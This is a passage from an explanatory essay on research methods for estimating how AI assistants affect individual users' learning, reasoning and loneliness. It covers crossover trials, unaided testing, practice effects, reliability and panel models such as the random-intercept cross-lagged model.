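Information about subgroups can also narrow the limits on how many people are harmed. *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies the formula for pass rates separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics. In the imaginary trial with pass rates of 60% with AI and 50% without it, half of the students might have good earlier grades and half poor ones. If AI raises the pass rate from 90% to 95% among the stronger students and from 10% to 25% among the weaker ones, the overall rates stay the same. At most 5% of the stronger students can be harmed, since only 5% fail after using AI. Among the weaker students the limit is 10%, since only 10% would pass without AI. The limit for all students is the average of the two, 7.5%, instead of the 40% calculated without the grades.

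Subgroup results can also reveal harm that the overall result hides. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 80% among the stronger students and rises from 10% to 40% among the weaker ones, the overall rates are again 50% and 60%. At least 10% of the stronger students must then have been harmed, which is 5% of all students.

Trials are often too small to detect differences in effect between groups of users. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected people differently according to the strength of their social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. But when participants are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. If the true effect were 0.30 standard deviations in one group and 0.10 in the other, a trial of this size would miss the difference about three times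 out of four. The null results therefore make very large differences between these groups less likely, but they do not show that everyone responded alike.

The opposite mistake is to read chance variation as a difference in how people respond. The statistician Stephen Senn has long warned about this in medicine. *The complicated hunt for personalised data* (Horizons, 2018) reports his view that a clinical trial usually cannot show which patients the treatment helped. In it, he describes the idea that patients react very differently to a therapy as a hypothesis that researchers have barely tested.

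*Individual response to treatment* illustrates the warning with BHAT, a trial in heart patients. Horwitz and colleagues had used the trial to argue that a treatment that helps on average may harm some patients. Senn and Frank Harrell reanalysed the data and found that results varied between treatment centres no more than expected by chance.

Chance can make patients look like "responders", those a trial report counts as having benefited, and it can also distort a count of students who score higher with an assistant. The article explains that if the luck in two measurements is independent, their difference has twice the variance of one measurement. Suppose AI raises every student's score by exactly 3 points and luck on each test has a standard deviation of 6. The difference between a student's scores with and without AI then has a standard deviation of about 8.5. If a researcher calls everyone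 who gains at least 5 points a responder, 41% of students will qualify, although all benefit equally.

Repeating the comparison exposes the error. In a *crossover trial*, each participant goes through both conditions, and in a repeated crossover they do so at least twice. If the 41% are responders only by luck, 17% of all students will qualify both times, whereas the same 41% will qualify again if they really do respond consistently and the measurements are precise. *Investigating variability in patient response to treatment* (2011) uses a repeated crossover to separate lasting differences in how patients respond from ordinary variation in their measurements.

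Each student has two measured differences between AI and no AI, one from each round. If the effects are stable and the luck in each round is independent, the two differences share only the student's true effect, so their covariance across students equals the variance of the individual effects. For example, if each difference has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.25, the covariance is 25 and the individual effects have a standard deviation of 5. If those effects follow a bell curve with a mean gain of 3 points, AI harms 27% of students. An ordinary two-group trial could only place that share within a wide range.

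Testing the same users in successive rounds, with and without the assistant, works for immediate reactions, such as how pleasant a conversation feels. It works much less well for learning, because students keep what they learned in earlier rounds. Using a new topic in each round would help, unless the assistant also changes how students study. Trials randomised within one person have the same problem.

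If Senn's warning applied to assistants, and almost everyone responded to them in nearly the same way, the average effect would also be a good estimate of the effect on Lena. There is more reason to expect varied effects from an assistant than from a tablet, because assistants give different people different answers, but researchers still have to demonstrate that variation.

### One model for everyone

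For some decisions, the average effect is the right quantity to measure. If a company has to offer the same model to all its users and wants to maximise the total benefit, it should choose the model with the better average effect. It does not need to know which individuals gain or lose. Even small average effects can matter. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that modest effects on individuals can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

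The company should also use the trial to look at the tails, meaning the people with the best and especially the worst outcomes. In the imaginary trial with averages of 63 and 60, 2.8% of students with AI scored below 40, compared with 2.3% of those without it. Among 100 million similar students, AI would therefore raise the average but leave about 500,000 more students below 40. The trial does not identify these students, but the company can consider their number when it chooses a model.

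Current trials are too small to measure rare outcomes. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial would need about 150,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%. Few academic researchers can recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could randomly assign enough of them to two versions of a model.

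Users' preferences cannot replace measurements of these effects. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that followed the majority would pick the version that lowered average social satisfaction in the three-week trial.

The case for averages depends on the moral assumption that a gain to one user can make up for an equal loss to another. Someone who thinks a company has a special duty not to make its users worse off will want to know how many people a model harms, even if others gain more. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* points out that when effects vary a lot relative to their average, a treatment may harm many people, so it is unclear whether everyone should get it. The average is also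 not enough when a company can offer different models to different people, because the company then faces the same question as Lena, who is deciding only for herself.

### What the assistant replaces

Trials measure an effect relative to some alternative, and they differ in the alternative they use. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* argues that this choice can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. Its first example is an experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they were right. But in one version, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, some of these people might have talked to a friend or spouse, who could be at least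 as ready to take their side.

In research on loneliness, the measured benefit of a chatbot depends on the alternative it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. In a longer trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. Tappin cites another experiment in which a chatbot did better than journaling, so the choice of alternative does not fully explain why the results differ.

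Tappin thinks no single point of comparison for AI use is right for every purpose. But to learn how AI use affects people's lives, researchers need to compare it with what those people would otherwise have been doing, and they know little about that. Tappin recommends finding out with time-use diaries, digital records and experiments in which people give up the technology for a while.

What people would do without the assistant also differs, so its effect on them can differ even if it teaches everyone equally well. Suppose an hour with an assistant adds 4 points to any student's next test. If Lena would otherwise have spent the hour with a good tutor and gained 6 points, the effect on her is −2. If a classmate would have spent it scrolling through videos and gained nothing, the effect on the classmate is +4. A trial that told everyone in the control group to watch videos would give an estimate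 of +4 for both students, which has the wrong sign for Lena.

Wide adoption can change the alternatives to using AI. In Tappin's example, a friend you would have called may now be busy with a chatbot. The usual mathematics of individual effects, including that in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This is a reasonable approximation for an online trial of a few hundred strangers, but less so when a whole school starts using assistants. If Lena's classmates stop meeting to study together, she will not get the study group back by giving up her assistant.

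## Measuring change in one person's reasoning

Lena wants to know whether a year with her assistant has changed how she reasons. Any study design needs repeated measurements of how well she does with the assistant, how well she does without it, and whether she still has habits such as checking an answer or framing a problem herself. Each needs to be measured separately because any of them can change while the others stay the same.

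### With the assistant and without it

Suppose Lena solves 60% of a set of problems on her own, and her assistant corrects half of her mistakes. Together they get 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 80%. A year later she solves only 54% on her own, but a better assistant now corrects 80% of her mistakes, so together they get 54 + 0.8 × 46, or about 91%. If her own ability had stayed at 60%, they would have gotten 92% together. Her 6-point decline lowers their combined score by about 1 point, which the improvement in the assistant more than offsets.

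*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that higher scores with AI do not establish that human capability has improved. For example, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor scored 36 percentage points higher during practice than students without AI. On an unaided exam minutes later, the difference was −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.3. A second group, who used a chatbot without the tutor's safeguards, scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than students without AI. The original analysis treated this as a real loss, but with a method suited to the small number of classrooms, the interval runs from −12.4 to +1.5, which includes zero.

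To see whether Lena lost skill, we need to compare her unaided scores at different times, and ideally also compare them with the scores she would have had without the assistant. The gap between her assisted and unaided scores does not measure lost skill, because it can also grow when the assistant changes. Her gap grew from 20 points to 37, but the change in the assistant alone would have raised it to 32. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, doing worse when a useful tool is taken away is not in itself evidence that using the tool caused harm.

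That last comparison matters because people often improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the two unaided phases. If Lena would also have improved without AI, an unaided score that stays flat for a year could hide a loss. In the final phase, people who had used AI solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. However, participants chose whether to ask for help, and the weaker ones may have asked more often.

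### What an unaided test should contain

Two students can use an assistant equally often and practise very different things. One might have it polish sentences, while another has it produce the central argument. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes who carries out a step from who decides the goal, what counts as a good answer and when to stop. The paper is purely theoretical, but it suggests that researchers who want to detect long-term change should include tasks in which people find errors or identify problems themselves, as well as new problems to solve without AI.

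A single score on a test taken without AI can miss important changes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students trained with an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of case. Working alone afterwards, they made errors on 26% of such cases, compared with 1% for students who had trained without AI. On the other cases, they made slightly fewer errors than the comparison group. A test made up only of those other cases would not have shown any harm from the AI.

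The mix of correct answers in a test also affects how its scores can be interpreted. In a second medical experiment, students who had received feedback during AI-supported training later got 56% of one type of case right, while students who had received only the AI's advice got 48%. But the correct answer to every case of this type was "positive", so the first group may just have become more likely to answer "positive". They did worse than the second group on the remaining cases, getting 74% right against 78%. An error-finding test for Lena would have the same flaw if every AI answer in it were wrong, because she could get full marks by rejecting everything.

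### Practice effects and parallel forms

People usually score higher the second time they take a test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes: the ability itself improves, distractions such as unfamiliarity matter less, or people pick up skills that help only on that test. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. The gains do not seem to extend to broader abilities, which suggests that they come from test-specific skills.

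On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a practice effect of 4 points would make Lena's 6-point loss look like a loss of 2. One precaution is to let her practise before the first test that counts. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis in which scores rose until about the third test and then levelled off, although Sommer and Arendasy note that the number of tests before scores level off depends on the ability being tested.

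Heavy practice can also change what a test measures. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports that, for the young adults in the COGITO Study, performance on one version of the working memory tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with a separate reasoning test before the 100 or so daily sessions and 0.51 afterwards. More obviously, anyone who remembers the answer to a reasoning puzzle no longer needs to reason. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) cites an argument that repeated exposure has turned the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, into "mindless memorisation".

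The usual remedy is *parallel forms*, different versions of a test that are meant to be equally hard. They are difficult to write. Changing only the names and numbers in a puzzle keeps its difficulty the same, but according to Sommer and Arendasy, the practice effect is then often almost as large as with an identical test. Changing the steps needed to solve the puzzle reduces the practice effect but may make it easier or harder. Test developers therefore try out new items on many people, or generate them from features whose effect on difficulty they already know.

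A difference in difficulty between two tests can look like a change in the person taking them. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), students averaged 68% on an unaided test before a session with an AI tutor and 53% on another afterwards. Unless the two tests were equally hard, the 15-point drop does not show that anyone got worse at mathematics.

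The same problem affects evidence from workplaces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterward. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, so the comparison is much like giving the doctors a harder second test.

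### How large a change has to be

Even with perfectly matched forms, a score contains some luck. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from measurement error. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the calculation is:

standard error of one score = 10 × √(1 − 0.8) = 4.5 points

standard error of the difference between two scores = 4.5 × √2 = 6.3 points

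smallest reliable change at the 95% level = 1.96 × 6.3 = 12.4 points

If Lena's reasoning stayed exactly the same, her two scores would differ by more than 12.4 points only 5% of the time. A smaller difference does not show that she stayed the same, because if she truly lost 6 points, one test before and one after would detect the loss about one time in six.

Averaging several tests helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out. With *n* tests before and *n* after, the threshold falls to 12.4/√n if the errors are independent.

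| Tests before and again after | Smallest reliable change | Chance of detecting a true 6-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 points | 16% |
| 2 | 8.8 points | 27% |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 56% |
| 9 | 4.1 points | 81% |
| 16 | 3.1 points | 97% |

Nine tests on one afternoon would not be enough, because a bad night's sleep could lower all nine scores. Spreading them over different days helps, but the errors may still not be fully independent. In *Feasibility of Digital Memory Assessments in an Unsupervised and Remote Study Setting*, the correlation between single sessions was 0.64–0.74 for three memory tasks. Averaging two sessions raised the range to 0.72–0.81. If the errors had been fully independent, averaging would have raised it to about 0.78–0.85.

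Parallel forms can raise the threshold. In *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)*, people who took the same form of a short cognitive test twice, four weeks apart, gained about 2 points, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.88. Another 39 people, who took a different form the second time, showed no evidence of a practice effect, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.55. For a test with a standard deviation of 10, using these correlations as reliabilities gives a threshold of 9.6 points for the same form and 18.6 for different forms. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few people.

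Researchers can subtract the average practice effect, but some people gain more from practice than others. Sommer and Arendasy report that more able people gain more. If individual practice effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the threshold for single tests rises only from 12.4 to 13.7. For averages of 16 tests, it rises from 3.1 to 6.6, because averaging does not remove the uncertainty about how much a person gained from practice.

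If Lena crosses the threshold, measurement error is an unlikely explanation, but a new school or a stressful year could have caused the change as easily as the assistant.

### Whether a test can follow one person

The reliability of 0.8 describes how well a test tells people apart, but a test can do this very well and still be poor at tracking changes in one person. Singh, Strong and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples*, had 326 adults take tests lasting a few minutes or less on their phones, 30 or 45 times each. Averaged over all occasions, the tests distinguished between people almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99. Their reliability for measuring how one person's performance differed between occasions ranged from 0.20, for keeping track of moving dots, to 0.80, for reacting quickly to a symbol.

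A good test can still produce a low figure if people's ability hardly varies, because there is little change to detect. Not all the fluctuations are noise, either. Participants reported an interruption in about a quarter of the sessions, and they did worse on the memory and attention tests in those sessions. If Lena uses her assistant most on busy days, when she is also interrupted more, the interruptions alone could make AI use look harmful. More testing helps to some extent. *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity* found that more questions per session and an extra session each day made estimates of change within a person more reliable.

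A test may also measure something different within a person than it does between people. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so psychologists can use a memory task as a rough substitute for a reasoning test. In the COGITO data, this pattern was much weaker within people. The researchers used the relationships they had found between people to predict each person's daily score on one task from that day's scores on eight others. Once they had removed long-term trends, the predictions for almost every task were no better than guessing the person's own average. A memory game that suits daily use may therefore be a poor way to track changes in Lena's reasoning, and the reasoning puzzles that would measure it directly are hard to repeat.

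### Self-reports, tests and conversations

Self-ratings and test scores agree poorly in AI research, so asking Lena how well she reasons, though much easier, may not be a good measure. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which people rated their knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, and they tested knowledge of AI rather than reasoning. In the work on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a questionnaire, self-ratings explained about 1% of the variance in scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, though that test has its own problems. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on the task.

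These correlations compare different people, so individuals might still be able to notice changes in themselves. Two equally good reasoners might rate themselves 3 and 5 out of 7, and each might still choose a lower number after getting worse. To find out, researchers would have to collect self-ratings and test scores from the same people repeatedly. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) did this for two graduate courses. Students' average rating of their own AI literacy rose substantially, but their scores on a knowledge test did not change. This is a group result, but it gives little reason to trust a student's feeling of progress.

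People also misjudge how they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks but used it for 47%. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with their chat records. When an "oracle" role, such as having the AI make a decision, was among a person's most common uses, the person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Embarrassment may be one reason. In interviews for *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), students described uncritical dependence on AI only as something they had done in the past.

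Chat records avoid errors of memory, and some of their features predict unaided performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who explained their reasoning to the AI tended to do better later without it (a correlation of +0.36), and those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). These correlations come from comparing people with one another and are too weak to replace a test.

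Other studies classify users' messages without testing the users. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) labelled 491,685 user messages and found that 4.9% were "constructive", meaning the user developed, tested or revised an idea. But a student who works out a problem on paper and then asks the assistant to check the result may look passive in the record. Ru similarly points out that a user may accept an AI's answer out of blind trust, under time pressure or after a careful check.

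Short records also make it hard to tell real change from chance. In the mathematics study with the AI tutor, each student sent about eight relevant messages on average. A student who asks for the answer half the time in the long run could easily do so in two of eight messages one week and six of eight the next, without any change in habit.

### Proposals for regular tests without AI

Several papers from 2026 recommend testing people without AI at regular intervals. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose a "Human Cognitive Drift Rate", the change in a person's unaided score divided by the time between tests. Lena's fall from 60 to 54 in a year would give a rate of −6 points a year. Di Santi and Florida interpret a negative rate as a sign that the person is handing over too much thinking. But with one test at each end, the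 95% interval for Lena's rate would run from about −18 to +6, so the sign of the rate would be weak evidence. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, where they chose how fast skills decay.

Riva and colleagues propose that organisations measure unaided competence alongside assisted work, though they say the proposal still needs validation. They want employers to use the measurements to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals. This restriction makes sense statistically, because a test with a standard error of 6.3 points for one person's change has a standard error of only 0.63 points for the average change of 100 people.

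*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) advises users to alternate between working with AI and working without it. The advice follows a study that surveyed people three times, but the participants had not alternated in this way, so the study does not show whether doing so preserves their skills.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose measuring the "residual human state", meaning the abilities, habits and biases a person carries forward after using AI, compared with those the same person would have after a different history. They applied the idea to four experiments, using published results for one and reanalysing the data from the other three.

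One of the three involved 375 people with a mistaken belief about psychology. Right after talking with an AI that corrected the mistake, people's belief was 36.6 points weaker on a 100-point scale than that of people who had talked with an AI about something neutral. Two months later the difference was 20.8 points. Most of that reduction came from the neutral group, whose belief had weakened by 9.8 points without any correction, while belief in the corrected group had risen by only 6.0 points. The shrinking difference alone therefore makes the correction seem to wear off much faster than it did. These figures are still group averages.

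The logic puzzle study comes closer to what Lena needs, since it tested the same people without AI before and after they had access to it and estimated effects for individuals. But a longer programme of such tests would also give people practice at solving problems alone. If Lena spent an hour a week on unaided tests, they might preserve some of the skill she would otherwise have lost. Her scores would then underestimate the assistant's effect on students who never take such tests.

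## Panel surveys and diary studies

People in panel surveys answer questions every few months, and people in diary studies answer them at least once a day, so both methods can track changes in individuals, which PISA cannot. But the most common way of analysing panel data does not cleanly separate changes within people from differences between them. Most studies of AI users also cover feelings and working life.

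### A person's usual level

Earlier examples split a student's scores into a long-run mean and each week's departure from it. With real data, the simplest way to do this is *person-mean centring*. If xᵢₜ is person i's value on occasion t, and x̄ᵢ, that person's average over all occasions, stands for the usual level, then

xᵢₜ = x̄ᵢ + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)

Suppose Lena uses her assistant for 2, 4 and 6 hours in three successive weeks and scores 62, 60 and 58 on unaided tests. Her classmate Maya uses it for 8, 10 and 12 hours and scores 82, 80 and 78. Centring turns both students' hours into −2, 0 and +2 and their scores into +2, 0 and −2. Each student scores 1 point lower for every extra hour. Yet Maya, who averages 6 hours more than Lena, also averages 20 points more. A regression can estimate both patterns at once:

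yᵢₜ = a + W(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + Bx̄ᵢ + eᵢₜ

In the example, the within-person slope *W* is −1 and the between-person slope *B* is about +3.3. Economists usually get *W* by adding "person fixed effects", which give each person a separate baseline.

*Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that centring is attractive mainly because it adjusts for every stable difference between people, measured or not, that has a constant influence.

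### Cross-lagged models

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both may be true. Psychologists usually try to separate these effects with the *cross-lagged panel model*, which predicts each variable from both variables at the previous wave of the survey. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles on two-way relationships, which found that more than 90% of the analyses used this model.

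Let *x* be chatbot use and *y* loneliness, both measured as differences from the group's average in that wave. The equation for loneliness is

yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + γxₜ₋₁ + d

where β describes how far loneliness persists from one wave to the next, *d* is whatever the model cannot predict, and γ is the cross-lagged coefficient, which interests researchers most. A matching equation predicts chatbot use.

In effect, γ compares people who were equally lonely at the previous wave but used chatbots to different degrees. But two people with the same loneliness score may have different usual levels. One may be a usually lonely person having a good month and the other a usually contented person having a bad one. By the next wave, both will probably have moved back towards their usual levels. If lonely people tend to use chatbots more, the heavier user of the two is more likely to be the usually lonely one,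 and so to be lonelier at the next wave, even if the chatbot had no effect.

This can produce a sizeable false result. Suppose stable differences between people account for 60% of the variance in both chatbot use and loneliness, and people's usual levels of the two have a correlation of 0.5. The departures from those levels are pure chance and affect nothing later. Use and loneliness then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, both within a wave and between waves, and loneliness at one wave has a correlation of 0.6 with loneliness at the next. The model gives

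γ = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.13

The coefficient is 0.13 in both directions, which is about five standard errors from zero with 1,000 participants. A researcher would conclude that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, although neither affects the other in anyone. The model can also get the sign wrong. If using a chatbot more than usual made each person less lonely at the next wave, with a within-person coefficient of −0.2, the model would give +0.04.

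Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, described this problem and proposed the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*. It begins by splitting each score into three parts:

yᵢₜ = μₜ + Iᵢ + wᵢₜ

The group's average in wave t is μₜ. The random intercept Iᵢ is how far person i usually is from that average, and wᵢₜ is how far the person is from their expected score in that wave. The model splits *x* in the same way and applies the cross-lagged equations only to the departures from expected scores. γ then describes whether people who use chatbots more than is usual for them are lonelier than usual at the next wave.

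The model uses the way correlations fade over time to estimate how much people's usual levels differ. Stable differences between people contribute equally to the covariance between any two waves, while the contribution of temporary departures shrinks as the waves get further apart. In the example, loneliness scores have a correlation of 0.6 both one wave apart and two waves apart. If the 0.6 had come only from departures that partly persist, the correlation two waves apart would be 0.6², or 0.36. The model needs at least three waves for this comparison, but 39% of the 270 articles in the review used data from only two.

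The choice of model also matters with real data. Usami applied both models to six waves of a survey in which 4,671 Minnesota adolescents answered questions about smoking in films and their own smoking. The cross-lagged coefficients differed between the models in size, statistical significance and sign.

Some researchers still defend the older model on the grounds that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences, as Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects such defences. In its simulations under realistic assumptions, the model is very likely to find effects that do not exist and sometimes underestimates real ones.

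The newer model is closer to Lena's question, but it can misrepresent a slow loss of skill because it assumes that everyone's expected score moves in parallel with the group's average. If Lena's reasoning declined for a year while her classmates' held steady, the model would treat her early scores as temporarily high and her late ones as temporarily low, around a fixed level. Other models can represent such a decline by adding a growth curve for each person.

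### Loneliness and chatbots

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all of them. In each survey, about 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, in the past four months.

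Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that increased chatbot use predicted increased isolation at the next survey. But they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader, more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

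The study is therefore better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier. The single question may have measured a specific feeling that chatbots affect, or the result may be due to chance. The broader measure may also have missed a small effect because its scores are stable, leaving little change for chatbot use to predict. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

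The published abstract does not specify the statistical model, which matters because the older cross-lagged model can show effects in both directions when there are none. Even with a random-intercept model, the estimates would depend on people whose chatbot use changed. In each survey, most participants reported no social use, and data from those who never reported any cannot show what happens when a person's use rises.

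In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI chatbots reported more anxiety about social interaction at the next wave, with a coefficient of about 0.16 in both intervals. They also reported less loneliness, though this association was clear only between the second and third waves. The software found no stable set of estimates for the random-intercept model, so Hu's conclusions rest on the older model.

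Hu improved that model by also using each variable's first-wave value to predict its third-wave value. Two earlier scores give a better estimate of a person's usual level than one does. The same addition would reduce the false coefficient in the example from 0.13 to about 0.08. Hu's result could therefore partly or wholly reflect a stable tendency of anxious students to feel supported by chatbots. Hu describes it only as a predictive association. The paper's figures on depression, which the model controls for, also look inconsistent. The mean and standard deviation barely change between the second and third waves, but the share of students above a screening threshold rises from 55.0% to 72.9%.

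Three waves of data are sometimes enough for a random-intercept model. *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement* reports one that fitted three waves very well, with coefficients constrained to be the same in both intervals to reduce the number of estimates. But *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that this type of model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four waves.

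Associations found by comparing people at one time can also disappear when the same people are followed over time. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. When participants were compared at one time, those who used ChatGPT more for asking questions or seeking advice were lonelier, and this loneliness was in turn linked to lower well-being. The study found no such link over the six months. It suggests that the effects may be short-lived, but perhaps ChatGPT use had no effect and lonelier people simply ask it for more advice.

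### Changing jobs

In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees to study how AI use relates to engagement at work, burnout and job satisfaction, and whether these relationships depend on having an employer with a clear plan for AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the association between frequent AI use and each outcome differs when workers report such a plan.

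| Outcome | All answers pooled | Changes within workers | Workers who changed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.213 | +0.064 | +0.153 (imprecise) |
| Burnout | −0.074 | No clear difference | −0.234 |
| Job satisfaction | +0.144 | No clear difference | +0.220 |

The pooled answers suggest that frequent AI use is associated with better outcomes when the employer has a clear plan. Most of this advantage disappears when person fixed effects restrict the comparison to changes within workers, including 70% of the advantage for engagement. Much of the pooled result therefore seems to reflect the kinds of people who use AI often and work for employers with clear plans.

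The last column covers workers who changed jobs. Gallup's data do not identify employers, so Makridis inferred a job change whenever someone's reported time with their employer fell by more than a year between surveys. Makridis then analyzed up to two waves before and after the change. Among these workers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout. With a plan, the difference was 0.038 (0.272 − 0.234).

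A job change is useful to study because it puts the same person in a new environment, but it is far from random. People choose when to leave and where to go, and a new job may also bring a different manager, salary and workload. Workers also judge for themselves whether their employer has a "clear plan". Those who are happier in the new job might rate the employer's plans more favourably, which would produce the same pattern even if the plans made no difference. The estimates are also noisy because they come from only about 3,500 to 3,800 observations.

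### Diaries of AI use at work

Diary studies can follow changes from day to day. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) surveyed 173 employees in the United States over 10 days. On days with more AI-supported work, employees were more likely to see that work as a challenge, which was associated with reshaping their tasks and more innovative behaviour. They also saw it as a hindrance, which was associated with anxiety about being replaced and more cynicism about their organisation.

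*Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a mixed pattern. On days when employees used AI frequently, they gained more knowledge, which predicted better performance at the end of the day. But they also experienced more information overload, which predicted worse performance and poorer recovery from work.

None of the panel and diary results described so far measures how well people reason without AI. The closest is Shao and colleagues' finding on knowledge gain, but an employee can learn many facts from an assistant without getting better at reasoning alone. Makridis reports productivity gains, but these are workers' own perceptions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI use brought early productivity gains and a gradual erosion of expertise. That is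 much closer to Lena's concern, though specialised expertise is not the same as general reasoning.

Researchers could add reasoning tests to diary studies. In *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology*, a review of diary methods, Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues (2026) mention workplace studies that have already included cognitive tests on smartphones. Such tests would still need to be reliable enough to detect change within one person.

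### An average of many slopes

A "within-person effect" is usually an average across people, although the phrase sounds like a finding about each person. In the standard random-intercept model, each person has their own usual level, but the coefficient γ is the same for everyone. The employees in the 10-day study might include some who see AI-supported work only as a challenge and others who see it only as a hindrance.

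A model with *random slopes* allows the association itself to differ between people:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + Wᵢ(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + eᵢₜ

The slope *W* now has the subscript i, and the model estimates both its average and its spread. Suppose the average is −0.5 points per hour of AI use and the standard deviation is 1 point. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 31% of people score higher in weeks when they use AI more, even though the average slope is negative.

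Sonnentag and colleagues recommend random slopes because leaving them out can lead to wrong conclusions, but models with many random slopes often fail to converge. Explaining why slopes differ is even harder. Sonnentag and colleagues think it rather unrealistic to expect replicable explanations from a single study with 150 or fewer participants. The 10-day study, which found that employees with a more favourable view of AI were less likely to see it as a hindrance, had only slightly more than 150.

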